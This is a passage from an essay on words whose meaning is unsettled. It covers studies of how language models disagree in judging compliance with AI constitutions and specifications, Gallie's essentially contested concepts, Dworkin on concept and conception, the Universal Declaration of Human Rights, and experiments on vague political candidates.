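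*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 for its model Claude. The study asked five models from other developers whether the answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed in more than 85 percent of conversations about whether answers complied with a rule that they must clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment.

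Much of the disagreement among the five models may have been about how the rule applies to conversations that have nothing to do with equality, as many chatbot conversations don't. The rule doesn't specify whether a cake recipe, for example, breaks it by not mentioning equal rights. The disagreement therefore doesn't show that the models had different conceptions of equality.

He and colleagues measured the spread of verdicts by their entropy. If a share *p* of the readers say that an answer complies and the rest say that it doesn't, the entropy is

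*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

This is 0 when all readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. A panel of five that splits four to one scores 0.72, and one that splits three to two scores 0.97.

The researchers then told all the models to read the five rules with the most disagreement in the same way. They tried twelve strategies, taken from the principles lawyers use to interpret statutes. A narrow strategy, for example, keeps close to the text, while a broad one follows the rule's purpose. Disagreement was highest, or nearly highest, when the models had no such instructions. So part of the original disagreement came from differences in how they interpreted the rules, although the strategies helped much more with some rules than with others.

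Rewording the rules had a larger effect. In this experiment, a single model judged each conversation twelve times, using a different strategy each time. The rule "minimize overall threats to humanity" had an average entropy of 0.41, the value you would get if one of the twelve judgments differed from the rest in every conversation. A rule that answers must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty scored 0.27. When the researchers' system reworded this to say that answers must not "promote or condone" them, the score fell to 0.03.

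Most of the seven people who checked the new wording saw no substantial change in meaning. But a cake recipe satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one, since it does nothing to oppose torture. So the new rule fails Richardson's first condition for being a specification of the old one. Readers' interpretations converged at least partly because the new rule requires less.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, examined a much longer document, OpenAI's published specification for its models. They generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other, and collected answers from twelve models. The answers diverged widely in more than 70,000 cases.

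Three models from different companies then judged whether 5,000 answers by OpenAI's models complied with the specification. Each pair of judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of the answers. That agreement is modest, because judges who flagged answers at random at the same rates would have agreed a little over half the time.

Zhang and colleagues traced the disagreements to different problems. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. One judge approved because the curriculum contained nothing false. Another objected that leaving out well-established science violated the requirement to be factual. The specification didn't settle whether an omission can count as inaccurate.

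Other requests brought two of the specification's principles into conflict. It tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but it also restricts information that could cause harm. If a request could come from either a researcher or a criminal, refusing it goes against the first principle and answering it goes against the second. Zhang and colleagues looked for such conflicts by finding requests on which all five OpenAI models failed to follow the specification. All five failed on 9.7 percent of the requests with the most varied answers and 0.7 percent of those with the least varied. The researchers reason that if five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may be at fault. The request might just be difficult, so they read examples to check.

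In a third kind of case, the models' answers differed but all complied with the specification. A user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence. Every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested legal ways to stay safe and others suggested nothing. The specification was loose enough to allow both responses, just as "Pay your debts" allows both cash and a bank transfer.

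The researchers designed these requests to expose problems, so the percentages don't measure how often the specification fails in ordinary use. Developers have also replaced most of the models in both studies. The examples are more useful than the rates because they show that ambiguity, conflict and underspecification can all produce the same kind of disagreement among readers.

### What a spread of answers can show

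Suppose 100 doctors read Ruth's file, and 60 say that respect for her autonomy permits a transfusion while 40 say it doesn't. Several different causes could produce this same split. The doctors might disagree about whether a remark to a sister can withdraw a written refusal. They might agree on that but differ over how far to trust the sister, or agree on both points but give different weight to Ruth's life. Some might have missed a line in the file.

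To find out why the doctors disagree, a researcher has to hold one factor fixed and see whether they disagree less. The researcher could tell all of them that there is a 60 percent chance Ruth still refuses blood. If nearly all of them then gave the same verdict, they had been disagreeing about the evidence. If they were still split, the researcher could give them a more exact rule about withdrawal and ask again.

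He and colleagues similarly gave every model the same strategy, and Smith and colleagues gave people the same definition of "defund the police". Support varied as much among people who had just heard that the slogan meant redirecting money as it did in the whole sample, with a standard deviation of 1.49 in both. Misunderstanding the slogan therefore can't have been the main reason these people disagreed about it.

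Asking the same reader twice is another useful check, because careless answers add to the spread even when people understand the words the same way. In Detroit, most people's answers in 1968 were consistent with their answers in 1967, so the difference between Black and white residents was not just noise.

Agreement among readers can also be misleading. If Aberbach and Walker had interviewed only white residents, they would have found that by far the most common definition of "Black Power" was Black rule over white people, and could have mistaken this for what the slogan's supporters meant. Similarly, models trained on much the same text may agree on what a rule means because they share reading habits, regardless of what its author meant.

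Two of Glass's participants defined "Free Palestine" in their own words, one as "Opposing genocide" and the other as "Kill the Jews". A larger survey could show how common each reading is among people who hear the slogan, but learning what a particular marcher means by it would still require asking the marcher or reading the rest of the placard.

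## Why people keep using words whose meaning is unsettled

Marchers use words like "free", and judges, diplomats and politicians use "fair", "equal" and "democratic" every day and argue about what they mean. If they only wanted to be understood, they could all say exactly what they want instead. One explanation is that people use such words to compete over something they all value. Other explanations are that open wording lets lawmakers state a principle without choosing a theory of it, lets opponents sign the same document, or wins votes.

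### A championship without a scoreboard

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) imagined a game like skittles with no points, judges or season. The team that plays best is the champion. One team relies on speed when it bowls, and others rely on direction, height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" and try to win over everyone else. At any time one team has the largest and loudest following, but the other supporters don't accept that it plays best. They disagree about what good bowling is as well as about who bowls well.

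Gallie thought that "art", "democracy", "social justice" and "a Christian life" work in much the same way. He called such concepts essentially contested, because anyone who uses them properly gets drawn into endless disputes about their proper use. He gave seven conditions for a concept to be essentially contested, and applied them to democracy roughly as follows.

| Condition | What it requires | Democracy |
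|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | The word credits something with a valued achievement | Calling a policy democratic usually praises it |
| Complexity | The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole | Elections, equal access to office, participation |
| Rival descriptions | People can rank the parts differently without absurdity | Some put elections first, others participation |
| Openness | The achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict | People raise or lower their democratic targets as conditions change |
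| Contest | Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs | Rival parties and states all claim the word |
| Exemplar | All sides accept the authority of an original example | A long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality |
| Development | Competition plausibly keeps the original achievement alive or improves it | Gallie leaves this open, since the competition may only inflame conflicts |

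Suppose the town of Aston elects its council every four years, and hardly anyone goes to meetings. Barton picks its councillors by lot from all adults and holds a public assembly every month, but nobody can vote a councillor out. Two people may agree about every fact and still disagree about which town is more democratic, because one thinks democracy is mainly the power to remove governments and chooses Aston, while the other thinks it is mainly participation and chooses Barton.

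Many people would say that Barton isn't a democracy, because citizens in a democracy must be able to remove their rulers. Gallie thought this objection mistook a truth about how democracy developed in the West for a condition that every democracy must meet. His view is tolerant, but it also makes it easier for a government that forbids competitive elections to call itself a democracy.

Gallie saw that a critic could deny that the rival supporters share one concept. Perhaps one group admires fast bowling and the other admires straight bowling, and they would have nothing to argue about if they used two names. Their belief that they are watching the same game doesn't prove that they share a concept, because they might be wrong. Gallie answers that the teams are competing for one title if each developed its style by imitating and adapting the play of an earlier team, the exemplar, and all of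 them still accept that team as showing how to play.

Shared ancestry alone doesn't make two groups rivals over the same concept. Rugby and soccer both descend from older English football games, but a rugby team and a soccer team aren't competing for the same title. Gallie can answer that the teams no longer recognise a common authority. But his exemplar for democracy is so loose that almost anyone can recognise it. Two politicians may both claim to be heirs of the French Revolution even though one admires its elected assemblies and the other its crowds.

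The defenders of Aston and Barton could disagree about how to run a town without sharing a concept, as contextualists say of Huckleberry Finn and his readers. So even if they carried on arguing after noticing that they used the word differently, this would not show that they shared one. Gallie explains well why both sides want the word, but his argument that they mean the same thing by it is weaker.

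Gallie is more convincing about whether such arguments can be rational. A wavering supporter of the direction team might change sides after the speed team gives a superb performance. Other supporters might stay loyal but admit that the performance counted in the speed team's favor. Similarly, a defender of Aston might concede a point to Barton after Barton's assembly uncovers a corrupt contract. Gallie held that no general principle could decide which side uses the word best, though an epistemicist would say that one side could still be right.

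Gallie hoped that people who understood all this would treat their opponents' uses of a word as a source of criticism and argue better. He admitted that they might instead give up on persuasion and turn to force.

### Meaning "fairness" without meaning a theory of it

Gallie described the teams as having different "conceptions" of how to play. Ronald Dworkin later used the distinction between a concept and a conception to explain how lawmakers can deliberately use open words.

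In Dworkin's example, a father tells his children not to treat other people unfairly. He probably has some cases in mind, such as cheating at cards, but he doesn't mean only those. Suppose his daughter later convinces him that it is unfair to make the youngest child do all the washing-up, which he had thought was fine. He can say that his instruction covered this all along and that he had been wrong about what it required. He was telling them to avoid whatever really is unfair, which is the concept. He could intend that without intending his conception, which is his own view of what makes something unfair and may be mistaken.

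The Eighth Amendment to the United States Constitution, ratified in 1791, forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". In 1790, the Congress that had proposed it passed a law that punished theft with up to 39 lashes. If the amendment enacted that Congress's conception of cruelty, whipping is still constitutional. If it enacted the concept of cruelty, the 1790 law may have violated it, and a judge has to decide whether whipping is cruel. In 1968 a federal appeals court ruled that Arkansas could no longer whip its prisoners with a strap.

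The death penalty is a harder case. The Fifth Amendment, which the states ratified at the same time as the Eighth, mentions "capital" crimes and forbids the government to take a life "without due process of law". Justice Antonin Scalia argued that the Constitution therefore permits executions. Dworkin replied that a rule about how the government may execute people, if it does so at all, doesn't settle whether execution is cruel. The word "unusual" is more difficult for him because it seems to refer to what governments commonly do, which a judge could determine by counting how many use a punishment.

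Dworkin's critics mainly object that his account hands moral questions to unelected judges. This is a serious objection to a way of running courts, but it doesn't count against the distinction. Someone could agree that "cruel" in the amendment means cruel, and not "what people in 1791 thought cruel", and still want legislatures to decide which punishments are cruel.

Lawmakers also have a practical reason to state a concept and leave the conception open. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who said that people who make rules for the future suffer from "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". A list of forbidden punishments from 1791 could not have mentioned the electric chair, and its drafters hadn't had to decide how much they cared about a quick death compared with a dignified one.

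### Agreeing on rights without agreeing why

Dworkin's father knows that he wants fairness, even if he can't define it, but the members of a committee may not agree on even that much. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that judges often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. Suppose three judges decide that a factory must pay a farmer whose crops it has ruined. One wants to deter pollution, another thinks people should repair the harm they do, and the third cares about property rights. All three can sign an opinion based on the factory's carelessness. Sunstein thinks people who disagree about an abstraction can often make progress by moving to something more particular.

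People can also agree on an abstract principle but disagree about particular cases, as voters in Ann Arbor and Tallahassee did. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights has examples of both. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it in December 1948 with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions, although the delegates included liberals, communists, Christians, Muslims and a Chinese philosopher who drew on Confucius. Jacques Maritain, a Catholic philosopher who took part in UNESCO's discussions of human rights, told a story about people with violently opposed ideologies who had drawn up a list of rights and explained that they agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

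The first article shows how the delegates managed this. A draft said that nature had endowed human beings with reason and conscience. Brazil proposed adding that God had created them in his own image. P. C. Chang, the Chinese delegate, objected to putting theology into a declaration for the whole world, and the delegates left out both God and nature. The final text says that human beings "are endowed with reason and conscience", using the passive voice to avoid saying who endowed them.

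In other articles the delegates agreed on a principle and left its applications open. Article 17 gives everyone the right to own property "alone as well as in association with others", so an American could think of a family house and a Soviet delegate could think of a collective farm. Article 3 gives everyone a right to life. The delegates rejected a Soviet proposal that it call for an end to the death penalty in peacetime, and countries that executed people could vote for the article alongside countries that didn't.

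Sunstein values incomplete agreements because they keep societies stable and let people who disagree deeply show one another respect. But when a text leaves its applications open, the people in power usually decide how to apply it. Britain and France voted for the article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that gives everyone the right to take part in governing their country, while most people in their colonies could not vote for the governments that ruled them. If the delegates had insisted on settling what the article required, they might have exposed this inconsistency, or they might have had no declaration. In 1960 the General Assembly called for an end to colonial rule and told states to observe the declaration faithfully, so the open wording eventually became useful to colonized people.

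### Votes for the vague candidate

The delegates in 1948 at least knew that they were leaving questions open. Voters may not notice when a candidate does the same. The economist Anthony Downs wrote in 1957 that parties try to be "as ambiguous as possible" in order to appeal to more people. (Political scientists call this ambiguity, but much of it, such as "I will cut services", is underspecification.)

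Whether a vague promise wins a vote depends on the voter. On a scale of options for public services from 1, a large increase, to 7, a large cut, Ellen wants no change, which is 4. One candidate promises a medium cut, which is 6. Another promises a cut without giving its size, and Ellen thinks that 5, 6 and 7 are equally likely. The vague candidate's average position is also 6, so her choice depends on how her dissatisfaction grows as the policy moves further from 4.

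| Ellen's dissatisfaction at distance *d* | Precise candidate | Vague candidate | Ellen prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* | 2 | (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2 | Neither |
| *d*² | 4 | (1 + 4 + 9)/3 ≈ 4.67 | The precise one |
| √*d* | 1.41 | (1 + 1.41 + 1.73)/3 ≈ 1.38 | The vague one |

Someone with the middle pattern is risk-averse, and someone with the last is willing to gamble. Vagueness can also help a candidate if voters are optimistic. If Ellen assumes the vague candidate secretly wants only a small cut, she will prefer that candidate in all three rows.

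Tomz and Van Houweling tested these ideas on 1,001 American adults in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009), using the same seven options. Half saw candidates identified by letters, and half saw a Democrat and a Republican. When the voter was equally far from the precise candidate's position and the middle of the vague candidate's range, 48 percent chose the vague candidate if the candidates were identified by letters, and 56 percent did if they were identified by party.

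These averages combine results that varied widely with the candidates' positions. When both unlabelled candidates were centred on the same point, as in Ellen's case, only 32 percent of voters chose the vague one, but 64 percent did when the candidates stood on opposite sides of the voter. A quarter of voters chose the vague unlabelled candidate when the precise one promised exactly what they wanted, which neither gambling nor optimism can explain. Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that some people admire flexibility, and others may have made a mistake.

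Party loyalty made people optimistic about vague candidates from their own party, whom they placed about a third of a step closer to themselves than the middle of the range. They didn't place vague candidates from the other party reliably further away. Being vague raised a candidate's support within the party by 5.3 percentage points and made no net difference among supporters of the other party. The gain amounts to six people out of 114, so its size is very uncertain.

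Voters seem to care a good deal about how a candidate is vague. In *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, Tiemann (2025) asked 1,593 Germans to choose between unnamed parties on a left-right scale. When a diagram showed one party as a point and the other as a range, 50.5 percent chose the party shown as a point. The share choosing the clear party was 59.8 percent when the questionnaire described such a range in words, and 74.9 percent when it described the other party's leaders as having avoided taking positions during the campaign. People may dislike evasive leaders more than vague policies, but Tiemann accepts that the experiment can't separate the two.

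Vague candidates have even less reason for confidence in real campaigns. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, Simas studied Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care in the 2020 presidential race and found that it gave her little or no advantage over two Democratic rivals. In *Choice vs. Action*, Krupnikov and Ryan (2017) also object that preferring a vague candidate in a survey isn't the same as acting on that preference.

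Yet vagueness is common. Tomz and Van Houweling examined 429 statements about future tax policy from the debates of 2007 and 2008, and fewer than half took a precise position. Perhaps candidates overestimate the benefits of vagueness, or fear losing support by giving a clear but unpopular answer. Such calculation explains vagueness among candidates better than among marchers, most of whom aren't seeking office. But it may explain why a movement's organisers prefer a slogan that both reformers and abolitionists can chant, which would encourage the kind of false consensus that Glass found.

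### Replacing the word

Reformers think the trouble these words cause outweighs these advantages. The mildest proposal is to keep the word in general but drop it whenever it causes trouble. The philosopher David Chalmers recommends banning the disputed word as a test of whether the parties can still state a disagreement. The defenders of Aston and Barton could ask whether residents can remove a bad councillor and how many residents take part in decisions, instead of asking which town is more democratic. They would find that they agree on the answers for both towns but disagree about which question matters more.

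Replacing an unsettled word with a more specific description seems clearly the best policy for a single decision, where it has few drawbacks. It has more when people are writing something that has to last. If Congress had replaced "cruel" with a list of the punishments it had in mind, the list would have left out whipping. If the delegates in 1948 had replaced "endowed" with a statement of who did the endowing, some of them would have refused to sign. The replacements may also be unsettled, since people can argue about, for example, what counts as "taking part".

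### Improving the concept

Other philosophers would keep the word and give it a better meaning, a project they call conceptual engineering. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine describes conceptual engineers as asking what we *should* mean by "marriage" as well as what we have meant. Opponents of same-sex marriage sometimes said it was a contradiction in terms, because "marriage" had always meant the union of a man and a woman. According to the essay, the word has not always meant this, and it would prove nothing if it had, because what marriage is also depends on the norms people commit themselves to.

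A legislature can change the definition of marriage and a registrar can apply it, but nobody has that authority over "democracy". A political scientist who defines it as a system in which all adults can vote their rulers out can compare countries more reliably, but Barton's defenders have no reason to accept the definition, which on Gallie's account is one more competing use of the word.

Improving a concept can also make it harder to hold people to what they said before. Suppose a party promises more democracy, meaning more participation, and after the election adopts a political scientist's definition that doesn't require participation. It could then claim to have kept its promise without holding any assemblies. Anyone who wants to judge whether the party kept its original promise needs the old meaning, even if that meaning was untidy.

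### Abandoning it

Herman Cappelen, who earlier defended minimalism with Lepore, argues in *The Concept of Democracy* (2023) that "democracy" and "democratic" mean nothing and that people should stop using them, much as Westen recommended for "equality". He presents this as good news, because better expressions are easily available and would let people ask better questions and argue more rationally.

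The claim that the words mean nothing is hard to accept, because "North Korea is a democracy" seems plainly false, and a meaningless sentence can't be false. A defender of Cappelen could answer that people are really rejecting the idea that North Koreans can choose their rulers, and should say so. That is a fair point about how to argue, but it supports replacing the word in particular disputes more than it shows that the word is meaningless. *Keep using “democracy” in political theory* (2025) criticises Cappelen's arguments for giving up the word even in academic work, where people have the most time to define their terms.

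Outside universities, abandoning the word would also affect existing commitments. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict several rights, including the right to private life that Ms Pindo Mulla relied on, only when this is "necessary in a democratic society". Judges have spent decades working out what the phrase requires, and the convention's 46 member states would have to agree on a replacement.

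Without the word "democracy", critics would lose the chance to hold a government to its own description of itself as democratic, though they might manage without it. In autumn 1989, demonstrators in Leipzig marched against the rulers of a state that called itself the German Democratic Republic. Cappelen might point out that their chant, "We are the people", doesn't mention democracy. But the meaning of "the people" is no more settled than that of "democracy", and the chant embarrassed the government because it had claimed for forty years to rule in the people's name.
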